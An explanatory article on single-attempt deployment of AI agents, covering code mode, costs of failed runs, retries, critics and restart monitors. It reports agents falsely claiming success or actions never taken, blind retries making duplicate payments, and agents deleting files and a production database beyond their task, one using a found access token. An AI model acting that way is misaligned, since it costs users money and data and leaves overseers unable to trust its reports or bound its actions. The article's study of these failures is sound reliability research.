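# Single-attempt deployment of AI agents that act on external systems

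## What it means to give an agent one live attempt

In single-attempt deployment, an AI agent may think about a task for as long as its budget allows but may carry it out only once. The rule is meant for work on systems that the agent's operator does not fully control, such as an airline's booking system or a bank, where a run that stops halfway can still have spent money or changed records. Many methods for making agents more reliable have the agent try something, look at what happened and try again, but under the single-attempt rule the checking has to come before the first real action.

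### Agents, tool calls and code mode

On its own, a large language model only takes in text and returns text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in ordinary software called a harness. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of coding models, describes this setup as a loop. The harness sends the model the task, a set of tools and the history so far. If the reply contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the history and queries the model again. Otherwise, the harness returns the reply as the final answer.

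A tool is any function that the harness can run for the model, such as a web search, a database query or a payment. The model requests one by writing a tool call in a structured text format such as JSON. The harness finds the call in the model's reply, runs the tool and returns the output to the model, as *Agentic Much?* (2026) explains in its account of coding agents. Only the harness interacts with the airline's booking system, but the resulting ticket is as real as one that a person bought. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's plan as the sequence of actions it commits to executing. Its examples of plans with irreversible effects include a misconfigured software deployment and an unauthorised financial transaction.

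In the older design, every tool call needs its own pass through the model. In code mode, the model writes a program that calls the tools as functions, and the harness runs it. Varda and Pai, in *Code Mode*, a 2025 post on the blog of the network company Cloudflare, reported that agents could handle more tools, and more complex ones, this way. They guessed that this was because models have seen an enormous amount of real code in training but only a few contrived examples of tool calls. They saw the clearest benefit where an agent has to string several calls together. In a follow-up post with the same main title, Carey calls the code "a compact plan", which is a good description of what the single-attempt rule governs.

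Code mode has spread quickly. Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026) announced it as the default in a product that connects agents to a company's tools. Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, compared it with plain tool calls on 119 simulated office tasks and three open-weight models. Code mode cut tokens, the fragments of text that models process and providers bill for, by 70 to 90 per cent. One model's success rate rose from 86 to 99 per cent and another's from 36 to 56, while the third model's small gain was within the noise. These are good reasons to adopt code mode, and they are unrelated to caution. Code mode also puts several real-world changes into one execution, so the quality of that execution matters more.

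### The rule

LeVine, Evers and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRefine*, state the rule formally. A task consists of an instruction *I* and a registry of tools *T* = {*t*₁, …, *t*ₖ}. Each tool comes with a name, a signature (the arguments it takes) and a documentation string. From these the agent produces a program *c*. It may spend as much computation as it likes on doing so, but "the environment is executed at most once per instance". In their experiments "as much as it likes" has a ceiling, because each method gets an inference budget. Writing *B* for that budget, the rule comes to two constraints:

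- cost of all reasoning before the run ≤ *B*
- number of live executions per task ≤ 1

*B* is the pre-execution inference budget, which can be measured in tokens, model calls, time or money. Live execution means running the agent's actions on the real system or, in an experiment, on the test environment that stands in for it. Within the budget, the agent may write, criticise, discard and compare drafts, but it may not use any result from the live system.

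An agent that may act at most once can also choose not to act. If it finds none of its drafts good enough, it can hand the task back to a person without having acted on the external system.

The program can still branch on the values it encounters, because the model can write the conditions in advance. For example, the model can have the program stop if no fare is under 500 dollars, or try a second rental company if the first has no cars. These branches are part of the single execution. The rule excludes runtime correction, in which the model reads the outcome of a live step and writes something new in response.

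Whether harmless look-ups count as part of the attempt is debatable. LeVine and colleagues hold that in tool use, running a test is itself a live tool call and may affect the environment. On this strict view, an agent that searches fares before committing to a program has already used its attempt. Coding tools commonly apply a looser rule. *Coding or Cheating?* describes a "plan mode" in which the agent may inspect a code repository but must not modify it. For a fare search, allowing read-only calls before the attempt is probably more sensible than the strict rule, provided that the searches are free and change nothing.

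### A trip that fails at the third call

Suppose a user asks for three nights in Lisbon with a flight, a hotel and a car, and the agent writes this program:

```python
flight = book_flight("London", "Lisbon", date="2027-03-04")
hotel  = book_hotel("Lisbon", arrive=flight.date, nights=3)
car    = rent_car("Lisbon", pickup=flight.arrival, days=3)
print(flight.id, hotel.id, car.id)
```

The first two calls succeed. The third raises an error, say because the rental desk closes before the flight lands, and the program stops.

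| | In the outside world | In the output that reaches the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | A ticket in the traveller's name, a charge on the card, a confirmation email | Nothing |
| Hotel | A three-night reservation with its own cancellation terms | Nothing |
| Car | No booking if the company refused the request; perhaps a booking if the connection dropped before the reply arrived | An error message |

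The ticket, the charge, the email and the reservation are side effects, changes that an action leaves in an external system. They remain after the program stops, but the variables that held the booking references are lost. The line that would have printed those references never ran, so the agent sees that the car booking failed but has no references for cancelling the other bookings. If the harness simply runs the program again, it buys a second flight and a second hotel stay before it tries to book the car.

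This failure is at least visible, but a program can also run to its last line and still be wrong. LeVine and colleagues give a travel-booking example in which a draft passes "-pool" as a hotel preference, an invalid argument that would raise no exception when the code ran. This is a silent failure, in which the run ends without an error message and leaves a wrong result or a wrong booking.

### Attempts, turns, actions and pass@1

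People use "one attempt", "one turn", "one action" and "pass@1" loosely, and an agent can satisfy any of them while breaking the single-attempt rule.

A turn is one pass through the agent loop, as in Anthropic's documentation for its agent toolkit, where a quick question may take two or three turns and a complex job can chain dozens of tool calls across many. GitHub's *The agent loop* equates each pass with exactly one call to the model. An agent that books the trip step by step might take four turns, one for each booking and one to report back. Although it goes through the task only once, it breaks the single-attempt rule because the model saw the flight's result before it wrote the hotel call. A code-mode agent can make twenty model calls while working on its draft and still have its one live execution unused.

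How much an action covers depends on its format. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an action is a piece of Python code, which can loop over many tool calls. When an agent emits JSON calls one at a time, each call is an action. The Lisbon trip therefore takes one action in code and three in JSON, with the same bookings made, so limiting the number of actions does little to limit how much an agent can change.

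Pass@1 is a benchmark score. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, defines it as the average success rate per trial, which is the expected performance of a single run, and estimates it from three trials of each task. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on training agents, also uses three attempts, and its protocol restarts both the environment and the agent's history before each one. That is possible because the environment is resettable: testers can return it exactly to its starting state. The score estimates how often a fresh run succeeds. It puts no limit on how many live steps the agent takes or repairs within that run, and it leaves out whatever the unsuccessful runs did to the environment, since the reset wipes it away. (Related scores, pass@k and pass^k, ask whether any or all of *k* attempts succeed.)

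An agent scored on a single attempt may have run its code several times first. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) reported 91 per cent pass@1 on HumanEval, a set of Python exercises. The agent wrote up to six tests for each exercise, ran its draft against them and revised the draft when it failed. The paper counts this as pass@1 because the agent wrote those tests itself and had no access to the benchmark's tests. That is fair for a function that sorts a list, because running it has no outside effects, but every test run of a function like `book_flight` would buy a ticket. In Rai's experiment, the agent also gets one score per task, but in code mode it may run up to three scripts to earn that score, in a mock world whose state can be reset.

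### Whole program, single turn or single step

The rule can also apply either to a whole program or to each block of code. In their main experiments, LeVine and colleagues apply it to the whole program, so the entire task gets one execution. They loosen it for AppWorld, a simulated environment with nine applications and 457 callable functions. There the agent may take up to eight turns, and their method checks and repairs each block of code before that block runs. Between blocks, the model can read what happened. An agent working this way would book the flight, see when it lands and only then write the code to rent the car. If the rental desk were shut, the agent could look for another company, though it would already have bought the ticket.

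An operator can instead restrict only the irreversible step. The agent can then search fares and compare hotels freely, but can make the payment call at most once. This keeps most of the benefit of feedback, but somebody has to know beforehand which calls are irreversible, and each step is guarded separately. A non-refundable flight and a hotel room can each be a sound purchase even if the traveller has no way of getting from one to the other. Dantas and colleagues warn of plans whose effects are "individually plausible yet collectively catastrophic", and they found that the guarantees of existing runtime monitors cover only single steps or short horizons. Limiting the whole program to one run forces the agent to consider the combination before it buys anything, but the agent loses the information it would have picked up along the way.

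### Where the rule came from

The single-attempt rule is defined in contrast to revision methods that date from the spring of 2023. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had one model write a draft, criticise it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. Scores rose by an average of about 20 percentage points over seven tasks. They hardly moved on mathematics, because the model could not detect its own mistakes. In 94 per cent of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. Self-Refine executes nothing between drafts, so it can be used unchanged under the single-attempt rule.

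Reflexion and Self-Debug learn from results. In Reflexion, an agent that fails writes itself a note about what went wrong, then the experimenters' software resets the environment for a new trial. The agent completed 130 of 134 simulated household tasks by learning over 12 consecutive trials. The method needs an environment that can be reset. Shinn and colleagues, who developed Reflexion, listed functions that interact with outside interfaces among the things that are hard to test. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) had the model run its code, explain it in plain language, and use both the results and the explanation to repair it. Accuracy improved by up to 12 per cent where tests were available, and by two to three per cent on database questions without tests, where the model saw the table that its query returned. These queries only read data,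 so the question of damage did not arise. Self-Debug also has a variant that relies on the explanation alone, which the rule would allow.

In CodeAct, a 2024 framework by Wang and colleagues, each action an agent takes is a program. They tested 17 models on M3ToolEval, their own set of 82 tasks that need several tools, and code had the best or joint-best success rate for 12 of the models. The strongest model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74 per cent of the tasks with code and 54 per cent with plain-text actions, and took about two fewer turns with code. But the test allowed up to ten turns, and Wang and colleagues listed the ability to revise after seeing results as one of the framework's advantages.

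LeVine and colleagues, at the US defence company Anduril Industries, kept CodeAct's use of programs but dropped revision after execution. Their May 2026 paper proposes RubricRefine, in which a model checks a draft program against a task-specific list of requirements and repairs it before it runs. In an appendix, they call this setting the "single-attempt deployment regime". They argue against relying on correction at runtime because a run that stops partway "may have already consumed scarce budget, triggered side effects" or changed outside systems in ways that are difficult or impossible to trace and undo. They present the one-execution limit as common to all the methods they compare, but they let Self-Debug execute its drafts to measure how much real feedback helps.

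They point to medicine, law, finance, and machines that act in the physical world as areas where the harm from a wrong action can easily outweigh the burden of extra reasoning. They state that these areas motivated the method but that they have not validated it in any of them. Their evidence comes from M3ToolEval and two other benchmarks, where no one loses real money when a booking fails.

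## What a failed or partial run costs

Outside a benchmark, a failed booking costs somebody money. LeVine and colleagues name three consequences of failure (spent budget, side effects and changes that are hard to trace) but do not measure them. Other researchers have measured each one, mostly in simulations. In two incidents in 2026, agents deleted real data.

### Money, quota and instrument time

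An agent that overspends on the early steps of a task may be unable to afford the later ones. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents avoid this. It adds prices to StableToolBench, a set of 765 tasks that require calls to web services. Each task has a budget of 50 units and 20 relevant tools. A call costs between 5 and 50 units, set at random for each tool, so an average call uses more than half the budget. A run that goes over budget scores zero, however good its answer.

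The researchers compared agents with no price information, agents with prices and a running total of their spending, and agents controlled by INTENT, the researchers' own planning method.

| Model | Set-up | Runs within budget | Average spend (budget 50) | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No prices | 34.5% | 102.1 | 19.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Prices and running total | 67.2% | 43.4 | 30.9% |
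| GPT-4.1 mini | INTENT | 100% | 24.9 | 63.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | No prices | 24.7% | 145.8 | 18.1% |
| GPT-5 nano | Prices and running total | 87.6% | 38.1 | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 nano | INTENT | 100% | 29.2 | 76.0% |

When the agents weren't given prices, they spent two to three times the budget on average. With prices and a running total in the prompt, GPT-4.1 mini still overspent on a third of the tasks and GPT-5 nano on an eighth. Liu and colleagues attribute the overspending to repeated retries and fruitless exploration. GPT-5 nano, a reasoning model, overspent less often partly because it was too cautious.

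INTENT checks each tool call before the agent makes it. A separate model, trained on records of past tool use, simulates the rest of the agent's plan on the assumption that every call delivers what the agent wants from it. This reveals which calls the plan involves. INTENT then allows for failures. If a call costs *c* and has a probability *ρ* of delivering, and the agent repeats it until it does, the agent will need 1/*ρ* tries on average, at an expected cost of *c*/*ρ*. The call goes ahead only if the agent can pay for it and

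*γ* × (*c*₁/*ρ*₁ + *c*₂/*ρ*₂ + …) ≤ remaining budget

where *γ* sets the degree of caution. Suppose a plan needs a 20-unit call that works half the time and a 15-unit call that works three times out of four. The list price is 35 units, but the expected cost is 40 + 20 = 60. With *γ* at 1 and 50 units left, INTENT would block the first call and show the agent the simulated plan, so that it can look for a cheaper one.

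Any method that refuses unaffordable calls will keep every run within budget, so the number of solved tasks is more informative than the 100 per cent figures. Three existing methods that also refused such calls solved 45 to 53 per cent of the tasks with GPT-4.1 mini and 53 to 58 per cent with GPT-5 nano, well short of INTENT. However, INTENT used 1.7 times as many tokens as the agent without prices with GPT-4.1 mini and 2.4 times as many with GPT-5 nano. The single-attempt rule also uses extra reasoning to reduce waste in execution, although an agent under INTENT still sees each result before it chooses its next call. The prices are artificial and both models are small and dated, so the rates of overspending may not hold for current agents.

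Overspending often shows up on the bill for the model itself. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, searched the public issue trackers of 21 open-source agent projects for reports of runaway costs and confirmed 63 incidents between 2023 and 2026. One user lost about $2,150. Another spent $235 in four days using the coding agent Claude Code. Khan grouped the incidents by cause, along with 47 related entries such as feature requests and gaps that developers had acknowledged. Retry loops were the largest group, with 27 of the 110 entries. When developers fixed a bug, they often did so within days, but Khan found no case where anyone caught the problem before it had cost at least one user money.

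The catalogue is good evidence that this failure recurs across independent projects. It cannot show how common the failure is, because Khan looked where people had complained about costs. A rougher check of 20 projects, picked by popularity alone, found similar reports in 12. The causes are also uncertain, because two people who classified the entries independently agreed closely on the type of report but only moderately on what had gone wrong.

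Spending limits can fail too. Some check the total only after a call has returned, so one call too many gets through. Two agents running in parallel can also read the same remaining balance and both spend it. In Khan's test, agents that shared an unprotected counter broke the limit in all 30 runs, but they never did when the counter admitted only one agent at a time. Single-attempt agents also need a software-enforced limit on their pre-execution inference budget, because an agent that rewrites its draft fifty times before acting still runs up a bill.

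In a laboratory, an agent can use up samples and instrument time. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026), an agent at the University of Toronto had to find which of 24 reaction conditions produced the most of an organic dye. The reactions sat in wells on a plate, with 0.2 millilitres in each, alongside four control wells. To measure a well, the agent had to request an injection, in which the instrument draws liquid from the well, separates its components and identifies them, mainly by mass. The researcher approved a limit of 20 injections and soon raised it to 30. The agent used 20, including repeat measurements of three wells. Two wells produced no usable data, although the agent tried one of them again. It suspected that the transfer of liquid had failed in both.

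Software between the agent and the instrument refused or deferred 12 of the agent's requests. Three exactly repeated an earlier call, and three were for a well already in the queue. Without the refusals, the agent could have used part of its allowance on duplicate measurements.

In the physical campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well, so the team used a simulation to test how a tight limit on injections affects the result. They replayed the stored measurements through a simulated instrument, with limits from 1 to 28 injections. The agent never identified the best condition with one or two injections, did so in two out of three campaigns with four, and always did with eight or more. At a limit of four, one failed transfer would remove a quarter of the evidence and might keep the agent from identifying the best condition.

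In simulated campaigns with limits of 8 to 24 injections, the agent reasoned for 10 to 24 minutes in total, while the simulation allowed 15 minutes of instrument time for each injection. The agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. With a limit of 28, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in sequence and reached the best one only at the 21st, but the team ran that version only once. The replay covers 23 campaigns with one model on one plate, so it illustrates how time spent reasoning can reduce time spent on execution, but it doesn't establish how large the benefit usually is.

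### Side effects and ambiguous errors

When an agent wastes money on a search, usually only the person paying is affected. Payments, emails and changed records affect other people too. If one of these actions returns an error, the agent may not know whether it went through, and has to decide whether to try again.

Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, staged this situation in AppWorld, the simulated set of applications that LeVine and colleagues also used. Claude Sonnet 5 had to pay each of the user's eight coworkers $200 through Venmo and then email them. The experimenters let the first payment, to a coworker called Alex, go through and then returned error 500, a general server error that did not show whether the money had moved. Two runs of the task then went as follows.

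| Stage | Run that checked first | Run that retried at once |
|---|---|---|
| First payment to Alex | $200 goes through; the agent receives an error | $200 goes through; the agent receives an error |
| Response to the error | Reads the record of payments to Alex and finds the $200 | Sends Alex another $200, which also goes through |
| Remaining payments | Pays the other seven coworkers | Runs out of Venmo balance and pays the last coworker with the user's card |
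| Total sent | $1,600 | $1,800 |
| Task's evaluator | Passes all eleven requirements | Passes all eleven requirements |

The evaluator checks who received money and whether each payment was $200. A second $200 payment to Alex passes both checks, so the run that cost the user an extra $200 received the same score as the correct one. Both the run and the test ended normally, with no sign of the failure.

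Lia and Dipta found similar duplicates when they ran 16 models on hundreds of tasks in which one required change returned this kind of error. The agents mishandled the error in 54 per cent of the runs, nearly always by resending the request without checking. In about half of those cases the application refused the repeat, so the agent avoided a duplicate only by luck. In 41 per cent of them the action took effect twice, or in more than a fifth of all runs with the fault. About one in five of the runs with a duplicate still passed the task's evaluator.

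Newer and stronger models did much better. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each mishandled the error in about 12 per cent of runs, against 78 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. Real duplicates occurred in 3 to 4 per cent of their runs, which is still a high rate for an agent that makes payments all day. The agents were no more careful when more was at stake. Averaged over the 16 models, they mishandled 54 per cent of the errors that involved money or credentials and 44 per cent of those that involved a reversible setting.

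*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested a fixed policy of checking what happened before retrying. It defines a tool call as atomic if the response accurately reflects what happened to the outside system. Real services depart from this in several ways. A request can time out after the server has acted on it. A change can succeed but take a while to appear in the records. An action with several parts can complete only some of them and still return a success code. Another user or program can also alter a record after the agent reads it but before the agent acts.

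Their simulator injected all four faults at three levels. At the highest, the probability was 35 per cent for a time-out, 25 per cent for a delayed record, 15 per cent for a partial result and 10 per cent for a conflict. One task was to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. The other was to record an invoice. A small Google model, Gemini Flash-Lite, did each task 25 times per fault level under each of two policies, for a total of 300 runs. Under the first policy, the model retried after an error without checking whether the change had already been made. Under the second, a wrapper around the tools checked this and allowed a single retry only if the change was not in place.

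| Task | Fault level | Success, retry at once | Success, check first | Duplicates, retry at once | Duplicates, check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Activate customer | Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Activate customer | High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice | Low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Record invoice | Medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
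| Record invoice | High | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

Each figure comes from 25 runs, so some of the smaller differences could be chance, but the drop in duplicates at the high fault level is far too large for that. The invoice task, like the Venmo evaluator, can count a run as successful even if it leaves duplicates. At the high fault level, blind retrying succeeded in 96 per cent of runs and left duplicates in 76 per cent.

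The comparison makes the wrapper look somewhat better than it is. Mansoor and colleagues told the retrying agent not to check, so its results show the harm from blind retrying, not how often an agent would choose it. The wrapper also labelled each request so that a server could recognise a repeat (an idempotent call), and some of its advantage may come from that rather than from checking.

A separate test on the customer task split the policy into its parts. Blind retrying succeeded in about 58 per cent of runs and produced duplicates in 42 per cent. Checking and then retrying if necessary gave 72 and 28 per cent. Checking and then stopping, with a report of failure if the change was missing, gave 80 and 20 per cent. The difference between the two checking policies is too small to rank them, but there is no sign that the retry helped. Each retry is another live call that can time out or complete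 only in part.

### Planning from a false picture

A check helps only if it shows what changed. In the simulator of Mansoor and colleagues, a correct action could take a while to appear, so an agent that checked too early would see the old record. Their checking software therefore returns "done", "not done" or "unknown", and if the result is "unknown", it waits and checks again. Without the "unknown" result, an agent could check for a payment it had already made, find no record of it and pay twice.

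A second attempt can be worse than the first because the agent has to plan from a state that its failed run has altered, perhaps in ways it has not seen. Suppose a payment returned an error, but the probability that it went through anyway is *q*. Retrying without checking pays twice with probability *q*, whereas the first attempt had no such risk. If three separate actions are in doubt, the system can be in any of eight states, and a repair that suits one of them may do damage in another.

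The error also affects later steps. In the second Venmo run, the agent's plan relied on the balance covering all eight payments. The balance was large enough at the start, but after the duplicate payment to Alex it covered only seven different coworkers, and the last payment went on the user's card. Each later payment was reasonable on the assumption that Alex had received $200 once, but the first attempt had changed the account.

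The person who takes over from the agent may have the same false belief about what happened. In 27 per cent of runs with no planted faults, the agents in Lia and Dipta's experiment falsely reported success or claimed an action they had never taken. The rate rose to 40 per cent when the task contained a single ambiguous error. A user who is told that the run succeeded has little reason to look for a duplicate.

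In September 2026, a developer described how Claude Code had deleted 48,000 of their files in just over 100 seconds (Fadilpašić, *'I broke something'*, TechRadar, 2026). According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same incident, the developer had told the agent to copy some files, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten repair tasks went smoothly. The eleventh was to rebuild the test copy, which contained 614 Windows folders that were really pointers to the developer's working files. While clearing up, the agent followed these pointers as if they were ordinary folders and deleted about 55,550 files. The task required deleting only about 7,300 of them, and the other 48,218 belonged to the working environment.

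The deletion also damaged the developer's repository in Git, which stores a project's files and their history. The index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names, but the stored contents were gone. An agent that planned its repair from that list would expect to restore files whose data the repository no longer held. Both reports are based on the developer's Reddit post, so the details come from one person's account.

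The cloud company Railway has confirmed another deletion, which the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates to 24 April 2026. A Cursor coding agent, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing. It deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose customers are car-rental businesses, along with the backups on the same storage volume. Abdelwahab wrote on Railway's blog that the agent had found an access token stored on the user's side and used it to send a single deletion request. The request was properly authenticated, and Railway's system carried it out as it would have for a person.

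Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported that Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, after early messages suggesting it was lost for good. Railway also extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. PocketOS could not have known beforehand that recovery was possible, because it depended on snapshots that Railway kept for itself. This kind of recovery does not extend to every deletion. In a thread on Railway's support forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer who had wiped data with a command inside the database asked for the same help. Although the two losses look much alike to the owner of the data, the reply called the cases "two very different scenarios", since the safeguard covers the deletion of a whole storage volume.

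Neither incident by itself supports the single-attempt rule, because both agents did their damage the first time they ran the deletion. Checking beforehand where the folders pointed and what the token allowed might have helped. The incidents do bear on the value of a second attempt. After each deletion, the agent was poorly placed to repair the damage because the information it needed was either gone or held by someone else.

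### Which actions carry which costs

The costs vary widely by action. An agent can usually repeat a free search or redo a private draft at will, whereas a payment can incur all three costs at once. A later action, such as a refund, can sometimes offset the damage but does not always restore the earlier state.

| Action | Spent budget | Side effect | What the agent may get wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
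| Search | A fee or part of a quota if the tool has a price; otherwise very little | Normally none | Results may be out of date |
| Draft | Model tokens | None while the draft stays private | Very little, since the agent can reread the draft |
| Email | Usually negligible | A message that the recipient can read and act on | Whether the message went out before a time-out |
| Payment | The sum itself, and again if the agent repeats it | A transfer, a receipt, possibly a charge to another card | Whether the payment went through and how much money is left |
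| Deletion | Usually negligible | Lost data and interrupted services | What is gone, and whether a usable backup exists |
| Laboratory measurement | One injection, instrument time and some of the sample | Less material left in the well | Whether the instrument drew a good sample |

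## When correcting a running agent helps and when it does harm

A retry can rescue a failed task, but it can also fail again and add to the damage. A small expected-value model shows what the decision to retry depends on. The model is illustrative and the figures for the Lisbon trip below are invented, but researchers have measured several of the quantities it uses.

### When a retry pays

The model has six terms:

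- *s*, the chance that the first run succeeds
- *n*, the chance that the agent or its harness notices a failure
- *r*, the chance that a retry succeeds
- *V*, the value of a success
- *H*, the harm from a failed run
- *c*, the cost of a run in tokens and tool fees

A single run has an expected value of

*sV* − (1 − *s*)*H* − *c*

A retry happens only if the first run fails and the agent notices, which has a probability of (1 − *s*)*n*. Allowing one retry therefore adds

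(1 − *s*)*n* × [*rV* − (1 − *r*)*H* − *c*]

The harm from the first failure is missing from the square brackets because it has already happened, whatever the agent does next. The retry is worth allowing if the bracket is positive, or

*r* > (*H* + *c*) / (*V* + *H*)

If failures are harmless and runs are cheap, even a small chance of success justifies a retry. If a failure does as much harm as a success does good, the retry has to work more than half the time. The term *n* does not appear in this condition, but it determines how much the retry adds, which is nothing if the agent never notices its failures.

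The operator could also spend the money before the run. A retry costs (1 − *s*)*nc* per task on average. Suppose the same sum, spent on more drafting and checking, raises the first-run success rate by *g*. Each extra success gains *V* and also avoids *H*, so the preparation is worth *g*(*V* + *H*). It beats the retry when

*g* > (1 − *s*)*n* × [*r* − *H*/(*V* + *H*)]

If a failed first attempt does no harm, preparation has to add as many successes as a retry would to match it. The more harm a failure does, the fewer successes preparation has to add, because it prevents some first failures, while a retry starts only after the first failure has already caused harm.

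### The Lisbon trip with and without free cancellation

Suppose a correctly booked trip is worth $200 to the traveller on top of its price, and each run of the agent costs $2. The first run succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The agent notices three in four failures and retries, and a retry succeeds 60 per cent of the time. It therefore retries on 15 per cent of trips, which adds an average of 30 cents per trip. Suppose also that spending 30 cents per trip on extra checking would raise first-run success from 80 to 85 per cent.

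| Harm of a failed run | One run | One run, retry allowed | One run after extra checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 (free cancellation, a few minutes lost) | $156.00 | $173.10 | $166.20 |
| $100 (the hotel keeps a deposit) | $138.00 | $149.70 | $152.70 |
| $400 (the flight is non-refundable) | $78.00 | $71.70 | $107.70 |

When cancellation is free, the retry is the best use of the money. Extra checking becomes the better choice when the harm reaches about $73, and above $295 the retry is worse than stopping after the first failure. These thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. If the checking added two percentage points instead of five, it would become better than the retry only at $175. If retries worked 40 per cent of the time, they would stop being worthwhile at $130.

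The calculation probably overstates the value of a retry. Tasks that fail once tend to be harder than average, which lowers *r*. The calculation also treats a second failure as no worse than the first, although a blind retry can pay for the same thing twice. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) counts a retry after a time-out as justified only if an idempotency key protects against duplicates or there is proof that the first call never ran.

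### Interventions that break good runs

In the methods described so far, the agent retries only after a run fails. Some systems instead use a second model, called a critic, to watch the run and interrupt it when the critic predicts a failure. Because these predictions can be wrong, the critic will sometimes interrupt a run that would have succeeded.

In *The Intervention Paradox* (2026), Vasudev, Russak and colleagues at the AI company Writer measured how often this happens. They trained a small critic on records of agent runs. It had an AUROC of 0.94, meaning it would rate a random failing example as riskier than a random successful one 94 per cent of the time. When the critic put the chance of failure above 60 per cent, the software either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. The researchers tested each response with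 and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence. The table shows the best of the four results for each model on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several look-ups, and on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | Success without critic | Best success with critic | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | −2.3 |
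| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 0.0 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | −25.5 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | +2.8 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | +1.1 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | +0.5 |

The same critic lowered one model's score by about 26 points and left another's unchanged. On a third benchmark, GAIA, which tests general assistant tasks, it helped none of the three models.

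Two rates explain the pattern. Let *R* be the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues and *D* the share of good runs that it breaks. The success rate then changes by (1 − *s*)*R* − *sD*, so intervening helps only if

failure rate > *D* / (*R* + *D*)

The more reliable the agent, the lower the *D* at which correction stops helping. In the Lisbon figures, the agent notices 75 per cent of failures and repairs 60 per cent of those, so *R* is 45 per cent. Because the agent has four good runs for every bad one, a *D* of just over 11 per cent would cancel the whole gain.

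Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring both rates in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without the intervention. In their 50-task pilot on ALFWorld with Qwen-3-8B, the intervention rescued about 12 per cent of failing runs and broke about 56 per cent of good ones, so the threshold failure rate was about 82 per cent. The agent failed on 89 per cent of the tasks, so the test predicted a gain, and the intervention did improve results on the full set of 202 tasks. However, an agent with an 11 per cent success rate solves only five or six of 50 tasks, so the estimate of *D* is based on very few runs. The pilot is more reliable for detecting a large loss than for confirming a small gain.

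A better critic would not have helped much. In a calculation on HotPotQA, intervening only in runs that were going to fail raised success by 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have added 7 to 11. This requires two complete executions, so on a live booking system the choice would have to be made between drafts, before anything is booked.

All of the damage on HotPotQA came from interventions in the first two steps of runs where the agent would otherwise have succeeded immediately. After an early interruption, the agent often dropped a correct answer and began an unnecessary search, which set off more interruptions. A crude rule that blocked interventions before the sixth step did almost as well as the best critic (53 against 54 per cent), but both did worse than leaving the agent alone (57 per cent). The study covers three models and two very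 simple interventions, and a more specific correction might cause fewer runs to fail.

Even an action that only gathers information can make an agent fail. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) split ALFWorld runs into two copies at the same point. One copy carried on, while in the other the harness inserted a "look" action, which returned an up-to-date description of the surroundings. In 106 tasks where the agent already had correct information, the extra look rescued two runs that failed without it and broke six that succeeded without it. Where the researchers had given the agent a description that was two steps out of date, the look rescued 17 runs and broke ten.

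They then trained a small program to decide when to look. For each run it estimates the chance of success with the look (*p*₁) and without it (*p*₀), and computes

(1 − *p*₀)*p*₁ − *λp*₀(1 − *p*₁)

The first part is high when the run is likely to fail without the look and succeed with it. The second part is high in the opposite case, and *λ* sets how heavily the program weighs the risk of breaking a good run. With *λ* at 2, the program stepped in on 16 per cent of 300 test runs, rescued 11 and broke two, which raised success from 70.3 to 73.3 per cent. A simpler detector of odd-looking runs stepped in about as often and raised success by two points. The difference between the two methods could be chance. Selective intervention can work, but training this program required paired runs from identical states, which a live system usually cannot supply.

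### Restart monitors

A restart monitor is a critic with a more drastic response: it abandons the run and starts the task again from the original state. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, derive how much this changes the success rate. In the notation used here, with *a* as the share of good runs that the monitor wrongly stops, the change is

(1 − *s*)*nr* − *sa*(1 − *r*)

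The first part of the formula counts failing runs that the monitor catches and the restart repairs. The second counts good runs that the monitor stops and the restart fails to replace. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of failures and wrongly stops 10 per cent of good runs. The monitor is right 90 per cent of the time. It lowers the success rate by five percentage points if restarts never succeed, but raises it by 35 if they succeed 80 per cent of the time. A monitor's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to whether to install it. The formula assumes that monitoring is free and that a restart restores everything, but a restart can rarely do so once an agent has paid for something.

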